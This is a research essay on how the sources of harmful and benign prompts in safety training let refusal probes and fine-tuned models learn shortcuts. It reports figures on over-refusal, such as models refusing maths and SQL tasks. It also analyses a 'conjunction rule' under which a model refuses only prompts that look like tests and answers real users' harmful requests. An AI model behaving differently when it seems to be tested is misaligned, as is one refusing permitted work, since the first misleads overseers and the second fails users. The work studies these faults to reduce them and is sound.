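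Artificiality is probably easier for a model to detect than harm. A bare imperative is visible in the first few words of a prompt, while harm depends on the whole request and sometimes on facts that the prompt doesn't mention. In Kaushik and colleagues' linear analysis, a model relies more on a correlated feature when it measures the causal one poorly, which also suggests that it would rely on artificiality here.

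*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives an example of data in which easy features can substitute for a hard one. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The paper studies linear probes that flag these injections from the agent's activations. In the usual data, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are other moments from the same runs. A classifier given only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, instead of the activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

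Probes trained on this data scored 0.97 or higher. They also flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are the same moments without the injection, and 98% of "look-alikes", which are harmless notices in the attack's formatting. They still tended to rank a real attack above its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had also learned something about the injection. The scoring model predicts this kind of mixture. The problem lay mostly in the data, because Kale and Vishwanath reduced false alarms by adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data without changing the classifier. Across six models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the twins and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the look-alikes.

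### Probes trained on prompts from two sources

The most direct evidence on harmful prompts comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Several research groups had proposed detecting malicious prompts with probes on a language model's hidden states and reported near-perfect accuracy. Wang and colleagues investigated what those probes had learned.

Each probe was trained on one malicious dataset, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, and one benign dataset of ordinary instructions, such as Alpaca or Dolly. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same two datasets. A Naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, so wording alone was nearly enough to tell the datasets apart.

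GPT-4o then "cleaned" the malicious prompts, replacing the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across four malicious datasets and three language models, the probes' accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure and the phrases that introduce an instruction. Accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca rose to between 83% and 100%. With Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, for example, the probe scored 99.5% on the original test, 20.6% after cleaning and 96.0% after paraphrasing.

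The meaning of these figures depends on whether "benign" or "malicious" is the correct answer for a cleaned prompt, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Wang and colleagues write in a table caption that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", directly beneath accuracies as low as 8%. If "malicious" were the correct answer, a low score would mean that the probes called the cleaned prompts benign, as a good harm detector should. But in the later discussion of paraphrasing, they write that the classifiers mistake harmless content for malicious when it keeps the malicious form, and correctly identify it as benign once the form changes. The correct answer is therefore "benign", and the probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

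Only this reading explains the paraphrase results. If it were wrong, rewording a harmless question about bread would have made the probes call it malicious. A plot of the hidden states also supports this reading, since the cleaned prompts fall in the same cluster as the malicious ones.

The cleaned prompts have harmless content in the form of a test prompt, as in the bottom row of the table above. For such prompts, the scoring model predicts refusal when form is more salient than harm, and the probes did flag them in most cases.

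The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. GPT-4o was instructed to use harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe might flag that phrase because it resembles the original or because it is odd. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o may also have made the prompts more like Alpaca's in style, as well as less like AdvBench's, because another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated Alpaca's instructions.

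Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on XSTest's safe questions, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. Alarming words therefore acted as a second shortcut, alongside form. Other kinds of classifier, and probes on other layers, failed in much the same way. Probes on models before instruction tuning also failed this way, which suggests that the shortcut features existed before any refusal training.

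The language models could apparently judge harm. When asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, three of them answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes had access to the same models' hidden states but learned to classify prompts by their form. This is some evidence that the hidden states contained information about harm but that it was less salient than form, although the same difference in form could have helped the models answer. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a better check.

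A probe's results also seem to depend on what the model is doing when its activations are read. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a request to classify the user's message and read the activations at the end of that request. This improved ranking on unseen datasets by up to about 4 AUC points. On two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe detects harm.

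### A shortcut through form, which is narrower than test-likeness

In Wang and colleagues' data, both the harmful and the benign prompts were written for datasets. On the benign side, a language model generated Alpaca's instructions, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's. A general feature for artificiality would have separated the two sides poorly, so the probes must have used narrower differences in form between the collections. The results therefore don't show that probes learn to recognise tests.

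Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two malicious sets, then tested them on unfamiliar harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Across seven language models, the probes missed between 57% and 100% of these prompts. On Dolly, they correctly passed 79% to 95% of the benign prompts. A probe that flagged anything test-like would have caught the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, which are highly artificial. The results are consistent with a probe that has learned how one dataset phrases harmful requests and passes most other prompts.

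The study shows that a classifier will learn to use a prompt's source and form when they predict the label, but not that it learns the kind of test-likeness that separates a tester's prompt from a real user's. If the benign prompts came from real logs, a general artificiality feature would predict the label better, because typos, personal details and half-finished thoughts would appear almost entirely in those prompts. A model might still learn several narrow clues instead of one general feature.

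Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for the same problem in a larger collection of 18 datasets, 12 of which were entirely malicious or entirely benign. Any feature that identifies one of those 12 datasets also identifies the label. From Llama 3.1 8B's raw activations, a classifier identified the source dataset for 89.1% of prompts. The figure was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The AUC of a malicious-prompt probe on the same model fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

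Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole drop. Disabling the 14 shortcut features he identified changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Mixed datasets, whose malicious and benign prompts come from one source, also showed a substantial drop. Removing the directions that best identified the dataset lowered performance on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the directions for provenance and harm partly overlap. If they do, a developer can't simply subtract provenance after training, and the scoring model oversimplifies by treating h and a as separate numbers.

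### Real chat logs on the benign side

Google DeepMind's misuse monitor comes closest to a real case of training on harmful and benign prompts from different sources. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their ordinary benign data included random user traffic, with personal information removed, and other Gemini training data. Cybersecurity experts curated both the attacks and the "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

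The probe selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives, and missed 8.6% of short attacks. The scoring model predicts more false alarms on benign prompts that share a source with the attacks. But the experts chose the hard negatives for their resemblance to attacks, which could explain the difference even if provenance has no effect. The hard negatives in the training data also discourage the probe from flagging everything in the experts' style, because it would then get them wrong.

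Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector of unsafe conversations on both generated and real benign chats. The detector, which extends an existing one called GradSafe, pairs the user's messages with an agreeable reply beginning "Sure" and computes the resulting gradient. It flags a conversation if that gradient points in nearly the same direction as the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The detector separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from 183 benign conversations generated by Gemini with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC was only 0.76 when the benign conversations were 2,000 chats from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. A threshold chosen on the generated chats flagged more than 90% of the real benign ones.

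The real chats were harder than the generated ones to separate from the written attacks, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that artificiality makes written attacks easy to tell from real chats. The detector compares each prompt with a fixed direction and never trains on benign chats, so it had no chance to learn that difference. The generated chats were also shorter, mostly two turns, which made them easier to separate. The result is better evidence about the quality of synthetic benign data than about shortcuts.

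A direct test would train a model to refuse written harmful prompts and answer real benign ones, then test it on real harmful prompts and written benign ones. Neither study did this. The older *ToxicChat*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), introduced a benchmark of real queries to an open-source chatbot. Toxicity detectors trained on existing datasets did poorly on it. Earlier benchmarks had mostly come from social media, however, so the move to chatbot queries may explain the poor results as well as any artificiality in the training data.

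### Current recipes

Training sets still commonly take their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reduce over-refusal, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts come from three safety datasets, WildJailbreak, Aegis and SafeEdit, and the harmless ones come mainly from UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction tasks. The two kinds of prompt can be very different. In the paper's printed examples, one harmful prompt asks the model to mock someone's disability, and one harmless prompt asks about the mood of a poem.

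Kim and Kumar also draw 10% of the harmless side from OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. As with edit traces, even one written benign prompt with no other distinguishing mark would return w_a to zero in the theoretical limit, but a small share of them may have much less effect in a finite training run.

WildJailbreak comes closer to having a single author for both its harmful and benign prompts. According to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), the dataset's creators used GPT-4 to generate 50,050 malicious prompts in 13 risk categories, and OpenAI models to generate harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A developer who takes only the harmful half and gets benign prompts elsewhere loses the benefit of that shared origin.

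In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) traced how individual training examples change refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. They used a smaller set of 100 harmful prompts with refusals from the Safety-Tuned Llama dataset and 100 harmless prompts with answers from Alpaca. Individual examples routinely interfered with more than one feature, and some had their largest effect on unintended ones. They didn't test whether provenance was among those features.

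*INSEP* (2026) describes a defence against abliteration, a technique that stops a model from refusing by removing a direction from its activations. The candidates for benign training prompts included near-misses from WildJailbreak and twins matched in content to each harmful prompt. Of the training pools compared, the best combined harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench with unmatched benign ones from Alpaca. The pools were compared for use in that defence, so the result is weak evidence about over-refusal or real harmful requests. It does show that a developer can have a reason to use unmatched prompts even when matched ones are available.

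With all of these recipes, a model can learn to refuse partly based on where a prompt came from. When the benign prompts come from Alpaca, both the harmful and the benign prompts are dataset writing, though of different kinds, so the risk is closer to the narrow shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found.

### Why real benign prompts are still worth having

Over-refusal harms real users, and testers are bad at inventing the kinds of requests those users make. Sheta and colleagues describe their generated conversations as uniformly polished and on-topic, with none of the emotionally intense or policy-sensitive material common in real traffic. A developer who measured false alarms only on those conversations would have approved a detector that flags nearly everyone. Someone assigned to write a benign prompt about filing cabinets is similarly unlikely to produce the traveller's message about a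 snapped key and a Thursday flight.

Real benign prompts also give a better result in the scoring model, at least for the people who send them. A harmless request from a real user scores −0.5 after training on one-author pairs. After training on mixed-source pairs it scores −1, because the training data contains requests just like it. This second score stays the same however salient artificiality is.

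These requests also far outnumber harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a model that refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse about ten of them for every harmful request it receives. When Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for their Gemini probes, they give false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on hard negatives. With those weights, a developer could reasonably accept some mistakes on written benign prompts, which few real users send. Answering real harmful requests is a much more serious failure, and mixed-source data contains no real harmful requests that would reveal it.

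## What fine-tuning experiments with twin prompts have found

Fine-tuning changes how a model answers, whereas a probe only reads its activations, so the shortcuts that probes pick up need not be the ones that control refusal after fine-tuning. Four recent studies fine-tuned language models on harmful prompts and benign prompts that resembled them in some way, then counted refusals.

### Ordinary instructions or twins

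Xue and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which initially complied with most harmful requests. They kept the harmful prompts and refusals the same and varied the benign prompts, using either about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca or 248 twins that GPT-4o had derived from the harmful prompts. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". All figures in the table are percentages.

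| Test prompts | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, Alpaca | Llama 3, twins | Qwen, before | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benign prompts refused* | | | | | | |
| Koala (general dialogue) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 | 3.33 | 43.33 | 15 |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | 10 | 96 | 56 | 6 | 90 | 75 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| SQL tasks | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
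| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless but alarming) | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 | 10.39 | 99.55 | 51.55 |
| *Harmful prompts answered* | | | | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 | 90.67 | 0.45 | 4.85 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 | 87.88 | 0.30 | 3.64 |

After fine-tuning with Alpaca as the source of benign prompts, Llama 3 refused nearly all the maths problems and SQL tasks. It answered nearly all of them when the benign prompts were twins of the harmful ones, though it trained on only about a ninetieth as many benign prompts. Qwen changed in the same direction on every test.

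Llama 3 complied with more of SorryBench's harmful requests after training with twin prompts (7.95%) than after training with Alpaca (1.36%). But the lower figure is weak evidence that the model learned to recognise harm, because the Alpaca-trained model also refused grade-school maths. A model that does that will refuse most harmful requests, whatever it has learned about harm.

In Xue and colleagues' table, refusals of benign prompts rose after fine-tuning in nine of ten comparisons and stayed at zero in the other, although they write that their method brings these refusals below the level before fine-tuning. When they repeated the experiment with two other training methods, refusals fell below the starting level in two of ten comparisons. Their summary score doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because they report it as 89.95 in one place and 70.72 in another for the same Llama 3 model before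 fine-tuning.

### Why a model might refuse arithmetic

A model that refuses 96% of maths problems is not detecting harm. It also hasn't learned to refuse everything that looks artificial, because its training data included 22,000 examples of answering Alpaca's instructions, which are artificial.

One reading is that the model learned to answer only what resembles Alpaca and to refuse everything else. The scoring model shows how this could happen. Artificiality can drop out, since every training prompt has it. In its place, let r be 1 for a prompt that resembles Alpaca and 0 for any other, with weight w_r. The requirements are

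b + w_h ≥ 1

b + w_r ≤ −1

The solution with the smallest sum of squares is b = 0, w_h = 1 and w_r = −1. A maths problem is harmless and doesn't resemble Alpaca, so it scores 0, a tie. If resemblance to Alpaca is twice as salient as harm, so that r is 0 or 2, the solution becomes b = 1/3, w_h = 2/3 and w_r = −2/3. The maths problem now scores +1/3, so the model refuses it. The model now refuses by default and answers only prompts that resemble Alpaca.

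Twin prompts rule out this possibility. A benign twin is harmless and resembles Alpaca no more than its harmful partner does, so the model can answer it only if b is −1 or lower. A maths problem then scores −1 as well.

The evidence for this reading is mixed. Xue and colleagues report that Koala draws partly on Alpaca, and that Llama 3, after training with Alpaca, refused less of Koala than of any other benign set. But Qwen refused more of Koala than of the maths problems, which the reading doesn't predict. The researchers point to words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are routine in SQL but sound dangerous in a safety context. That may explain some of the SQL refusals, but grade-school maths doesn't use such words.

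The training method also matters. In reinforcement learning, one of the other two methods, the model generates its own responses and a rule that checks them for harm determines its reward. The model is also penalised for drifting from its original behaviour. Llama 3 trained this way with Alpaca refused none of the maths problems and 2.1% of the SQL tasks, but it still refused 98.48% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 57.09% when the benign prompts were twins. Training with Alpaca therefore doesn't always make a model refuse arithmetic, but with all three methods it made the model refuse almost any harmless request that looks alarming.

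Fine-tuning on the twins left more than half of those refusals in place too, probably because the twins contain few harmless requests with alarming words, while OR-Bench-Hard consists almost entirely of them. Edit traces show that GPT-4o made the prompts harmless largely by removing words like "steal".

### Closeness when GPT-4o writes everything

Alpaca and the twins differ in topic, wording, provenance and number of prompts, and also in the answers attached to the prompts, since Alpaca comes with its own. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered. Two smaller experiments in the same paper narrow the possibilities by holding provenance fixed.

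In the first, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the twins at three distances from the originals and used the results as test prompts. Level 1 keeps every object and action and changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop any number. The researchers tested Llama 3 after fine-tuning it with the benign prompts weighted four times as heavily as the harmful ones, and Llama 2 after a similar procedure.

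| Test prompts | Llama 3 refused | Llama 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original twins | 71.37% | 66.94% |
| Level 1, reworded | 70.56% | 66.13% |
| Level 2, one element dropped | 64.26% | 62.25% |
| Level 3, several dropped | 45.38% | 31.73% |

Rewording the prompts made almost no difference, so the refusals don't depend on exact phrases. Refusals became less common as the content moved away from the harmful prompts. GPT-4o wrote all four versions, so a model that refused prompts only because they seemed artificial should have refused all four at about the same rate. But Level 3 prompts are also vaguer ("Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment"), and a vague request may seem less risky for that reason alone. Before the fine-tuning, Llama 2 already refused fewer of them, 3.21% against 22.18% of the original twins.

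The second experiment used the looser paraphrases as training data. Llama 3 refused 21.11% of Koala prompts after training with the original twins, 54.56% with level 2 prompts and 60.34% with level 3. The last two rates are about as high as the 57.22% with Alpaca. Compliance with SorryBench also fell, from 7.95% with the original twins to around 4% with the looser paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote all three benign sets, so its authorship can't explain why the original twins worked.

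The size of the first jump is hard to explain. In the paper's filing-cabinet example, the level 2 version is the original twin without the words "legally and". In the first experiment, the model refused level 2 prompts nearly as often as the originals, which suggests that it treats them much alike. One would therefore expect training on either to have a similar effect. The paper also gives only one figure for each condition, so a repeat might well find a smaller gap.

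### Why refusals rise together

A model may refuse harmless prompts because they are close to harmful ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a gradient-based definition of what "close" means inside the model. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that sound toxic rose together throughout training. For part of the run, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

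Their explanation starts from a known approximation for one small training step. Suppose the model trains on prompt x with target response y. The effect on another prompt, x′, is roughly

change in log-probability at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the step size, G is the error signal on the training example, and A converts changes in the model's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. K, the product of the two prompts' gradients, measures how far their outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′.

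In the scoring model, the score's gradient with respect to b, w_h and w_a is (1, h, a), so K, the overlap between two prompts, is 1 + h·h′ + a·a′. A training step that raises the score of a tester's harmful prompt by 3 units raises the score of its benign twin by 2, because the two share the intercept and artificiality. The same step raises the score of a real user's harmful request by 2, through the intercept and harm, and that of a real user's harmless request by 1. Refusal therefore spreads as readily to the harmless twin as to a real harmful request, such as the one from the employee outside her manager's office. Training the model to answer the twin counteracts the spread to the twin.

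Lu and colleagues estimated K for small samples of prompts, 25 of each kind. Toxic prompts overlapped heavily with harmless ones that sound toxic, and fine-tuning barely changed the overlap. Both samples came from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are minimal edits of its safe ones, so shared sentence structure and vocabulary could account for some of the overlap.

Their remedy adds a stage called contrastive refinement before the refusal training. It uses a set of harmless but toxic-sounding prompts and a set of toxic prompts, and adjusts the model so that activations at a middle layer are similar within each set and dissimilar across the two. It has little further effect on pairs that the model already separates. The later layers stay frozen. The researchers prove that, under some assumptions about how smoothly those layers respond, lowering the similarity of the activations also lowers an upper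 bound on K.

After refinement and the usual refusal training, the models answered more harmless prompts from OR-Bench: 83% instead of 72% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 71% instead of 34% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 85% instead of 59% for Llama 3 8B. Safety on harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and fell by one or two points in the others. Llama 3 also lost five or six points on two sets of science questions. Adding the same harmless prompts, with answers, to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 69%, 53% and 59% on OR-Bench, so how a developer uses lookalike prompts can evidently matter as much as having them.

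The two sets in the refinement stage differ in source as well as in harm. The harmless prompts were the 250 safe questions from XSTest, which were written by researchers. The toxic prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd workers' conversations with chatbots. A model could separate the sets by learning to tell XSTest from HH-RLHF.

One of the paper's measurements counts against this as the full explanation. Lu and colleagues found that during the later refusal training, the smallest model's probability of refusing rose for XSTest's unsafe prompts and stayed flat for the safe ones. A model that had only learned to recognise XSTest's style would have treated the two alike. But the refinement stage had used all the safe prompts, so the model may have recognised them individually. The gains on OR-Bench, which was not used in training, are better evidence that the model learned something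 more general.

### Boundary pairs on political persuasion

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on a narrower distinction, between political manipulation and factual questions. Training on political refusals alone made the model refuse far too often. In one configuration, refusal of the target prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but refusal of XSTest's safe questions also rose, from 2% to 74%.

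The researchers then added about 5,000 of their generated benign counterparts and tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs. Refusal of the benign members fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful members fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The drop for benign members is well beyond the variation between training runs, as two random seeds never differed by more than 6.5 points on benign prompts.

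The gain was local. In a later comparison, the researchers used a different version of the harmful data, trained for longer, and tested a second model.

| | Qwen3 8B, without and with twins | R1-Distill 7B, without and with twins |
|---|---|---|
| Benign members refused | 53.0% → 4.6% | 82.0% → 28.7% |
| Harmful members refused | 90.6% → 87.8% | 85.3% → 81.0% |
| XSTest safe questions refused | 13.2% → 13.2% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

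Training a model to distinguish harmful from benign political prompts did not improve how it handled questions about Python processes. To reduce refusals on XSTest, López-Ávila and colleagues needed other data, including 11,955 benign prompts containing dangerous-sounding words.

The pairs also contain a clue unrelated to manipulation. In the two examples the paper prints, the benign prompts are questions ("What role did the Australian Border Force play...") and the harmful prompts are commands ("Advocate that..."). This follows from the policy itself, because people usually ask for facts with a question and for propaganda with an instruction. A model could sort many of the pairs by sentence type, and testing it on the held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this because they come from the same generator.

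The XSTest results suggest that neither model learned to answer all questions, because the benchmark's safe prompts are questions too and neither model refused fewer of them. The models may still have learned to answer all political questions. Testing this would require harmless political commands, such as a request to summarise a party's manifesto, and manipulative political requests phrased as questions.

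In the same study, López-Ávila and colleagues took 5,000 benign prompts from an existing dataset and replaced the answers with ones that Qwen3 itself had written and a separate classifier had checked, so the two datasets had almost identical prompts. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one version of the harmful data and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. When a developer swaps one benign set for another, as in the experiment with Alpaca and the 248 twins, some of the effect may therefore come from the answers rather than the prompts.

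### Benign prompts with a suspicious look

A twin can also match its harmful partner in framing without sharing its topic. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) describe a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. They find prompts on which a model sometimes fails, then train the model on its own safe responses to them.

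Training on those harmful prompts alone made two Llama 3 models much safer but much less useful. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, went from complying with 11.5% of a standard set of jailbreaks to complying with 2.1%. But its refusal rate also rose from 20–22% to 80–84% on benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32% on plain benign prompts. A control model trained on the same number of plain benign prompts instead hardly changed on the plain test prompts, so the harmful data caused the rise, not fine-tuning itself.

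Gupta and colleagues then alternated the harmful prompts with benign ones that have the same suspicious framing. They again used the model's own responses as targets, so that the style of the answers would not reveal the label.

| | Before | Harmful only | With framed benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8B:** jailbreaks answered | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| **8B:** framed benign prompts refused | 20–22% | 80–84% | 49–51% |
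| **8B:** plain benign prompts refused | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| **3B:** jailbreaks answered | 20.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| **3B:** framed benign prompts refused | 14–22% | 90–94% | 66–73% |
| **3B:** plain benign prompts refused | 5.1% | 55.1% | 19.0% |

The scoring model reproduces part of this pattern. If suspicious framing, f, replaces artificiality and the training data contains only harmful prompts with that framing, the single requirement is b + w_h + w_f ≥ 1. The smallest solution sets all three to 1/3. A framed benign prompt scores 2/3 and a plain one 1/3, so the model leans towards refusing both, and the framed prompt more strongly. Adding framed benign prompts gives w_h = 2 and b = w_f = −0.5, the same solution as for one-author pairs. A framed benign prompt now scores −1 and a plain one −0.5, so the model answers both. In the experiment, refusals of plain prompts did fall by more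 than half, even though the added prompts all had suspicious framing. But both Llama models still refused framed prompts more often than plain ones, which these scores don't predict.

The real models fell well short of that solution, and the choice of harmful prompts seems to be part of the reason. The figures above are for training on the half of the prompts that the model failed on most often. When trained on a random half, the 8B model refused only 30% to 40% of framed benign prompts but answered 7.9% of jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts make a model more likely to refuse anything that looks like them, while a broader selection teaches a finer distinction.

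It's also unclear how much the framing of the benign prompts contributed. Gupta and colleagues argue that plain benign prompts would be less useful in the mixture, because over-refusal occurs mostly on prompts that look suspicious. The scoring model supports this, since with plain benign prompts its solution is the same as for mixed-source pairs, which leaves a framed benign prompt on the boundary at 0. But they didn't train a model on that mixture, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from matching the framing and how much from including any benign examples at all.

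### What stayed constant in all four studies

These experiments are good evidence that twins weaken shortcuts. Models trained with twins relied less on whether a prompt resembled one benign dataset, was about politics or had suspicious framing, though their compliance with harmful requests usually rose by a few points.

None of the studies varied artificiality alone. The harmful training prompts and their benign lookalikes were all written for datasets, so the models had almost no chance to learn to tell a tester's prompt from a real user's. The looser paraphrases by Xue and colleagues come closest to a clean comparison, but their content is further from the harmful prompts while the writer is still GPT-4o. Answering this question would take an experiment that changes only who wrote the benign prompts and keeps each one equally close to its harmful partner.

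## The rest of the training data and the missing real harmful requests

Developers never train a model on twin pairs alone. They mix the pairs into a much larger collection of ordinary tasks and conversations, without which the model would be of little use. Kim and Kumar, for instance, include harmless prompts in training to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

If the ordinary conversations come from real users, nearly all of them are harmless and few look artificial. Two prompts written as a pair by the same author still look equally artificial, but across the whole training mixture, looking artificial predicts refusal again.

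### What artificiality predicts across the mixture

Take 10,000 one-author pairs and add 980,000 harmless prompts from real users, which makes a million prompts in all.

| | Refuse | Answer | Share to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a dataset | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| From real users | 0 | 980,000 | 0% |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is, in bits. If a share p of the prompts calls for refusal, the entropy is

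H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. For the whole mixture,

H(0.01) = 0.01 × 6.644 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits

Now suppose the model can tell whether a prompt is artificial. For the 2% of prompts that are, refusal is a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. For the other 98%, the answer is certain. The average remaining uncertainty is

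0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 bits

Recognising whether a prompt is artificial therefore removes 0.061 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty about its label, or about 75%. It removes none of the uncertainty within the pairs alone, and all of it in a dataset of mixed-source pairs.

The share depends on how much ordinary data the developer adds. It is 38% with 20,000 real prompts and 86% with 98 million.

The calculation also ignores real prompts that look artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were evaluations or ordinary use. It labelled 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, many of them from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. If the same share of the 980,000 real prompts looked artificial, the 75% would fall to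 about 48%.

The same detector recognised between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations, so a recent model can detect the difference easily. But those evaluations tested alignment and capabilities, and often had obvious cues such as exam-style questions, so harmful requests written by testers may be harder to recognise as tests.

### Why the best fit exempts real users

Signs that a prompt is artificial would not help a model that detected harm perfectly, but harmless prompts are so common that even a model with a small error rate would misclassify many of them.

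If the model's harm feature responds to every harmful prompt and, by mistake, to 1% of harmless ones, it produces 10,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones on this mixture. Only 100 of the false alarms come from the testers' benign prompts, and the other 9,800 come from real users' prompts.

A model that refuses whenever the harm feature is active makes 9,900 mistakes, while one that refuses only when the prompt also looks artificial makes 100. The added condition causes no mistakes in training because the data contains no harmful requests from real users, which the model would fail to refuse.

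This is the conjunction rule, under which a model refuses a request only if it is harmful and also looks artificial. A model that follows this rule has learned something about harm and uses that knowledge to tell the testers' harmful prompts from their benign twins, but it doesn't apply it to requests that sound like they come from real users.

### What the scoring model predicts

In the scoring model, the mixture adds one requirement to those for one-author pairs, because harmless requests from real users must also score −1 or lower:

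b + w_h + w_a ≥ 1

b + w_a ≤ −1

b ≤ −1

The solution with the smallest sum of squares is b = −1, w_h = 2 and w_a = 0. A model that can only add the two features therefore relies on harm alone, even though artificiality predicts the label well, and it gives a harmful request from a real user a score of +1. Adding the real conversations also removes the small negative weight that artificiality had after training on pairs alone.

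The conjunction rule also fits the data in this additive model. For example, with b = −3 and w_h = w_a = 2, the model refuses only when both features are present. But the squares of these three values sum to 17, compared with 5 for the rule that uses harm alone, so the maximum-margin solution is not the conjunction rule.

Gradient descent takes a long time to get there, though. With the logistic loss, the model first learns to answer almost everything, which is correct for 99% of the prompts. When b ≈ −4.6 and the other weights are still near zero, the model refuses every prompt with a probability of about 1%. Each of the 10,000 harmful prompts then pushes both w_h and w_a up with a force of 0.99, while each benign twin pushes w_a down with a force of only 0.01, because the model already answers it 99% of the time. The total upward push is 9,900 on the harm weight w_h and 9,800 on the artificiality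 weight w_a.

The twins limit the growth of w_a only once the model begins to refuse them. When the testers' harmful prompts first reach a score of zero, b is about −5 and the two weights are about 2.5 each. A harmful request from a real user scores about −2.5 at that point, so the model answers it. Starting from zero weights, plain gradient descent needs roughly a hundred times as many steps to raise that request's score to zero as it needs for the testers' prompts. A developer who stops training once the model classifies all the training prompts correctly will stop long before then.

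A neural network can also combine features. Let c be 1 if a prompt is both harmful and artificial and 0 otherwise, with weight w_c. Only the first requirement changes:

b + w_h + w_a + w_c ≥ 1

The solution still has b = −1 and w_a = 0, but harm and the combined feature now share the weight of 2 equally, so w_h = w_c = 1. A harmful request from a real user has h = 1 and c = 0, so it scores −1 + 1 = 0, a tie between refusing and answering.

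The next table shows that request's score under four designs. In the last, a crossed design, harm and artificiality vary independently, so all four combinations occur.

| Training data | Harm and artificiality only | With the combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| One-author pairs | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed-source pairs | 0 | −0.33 |
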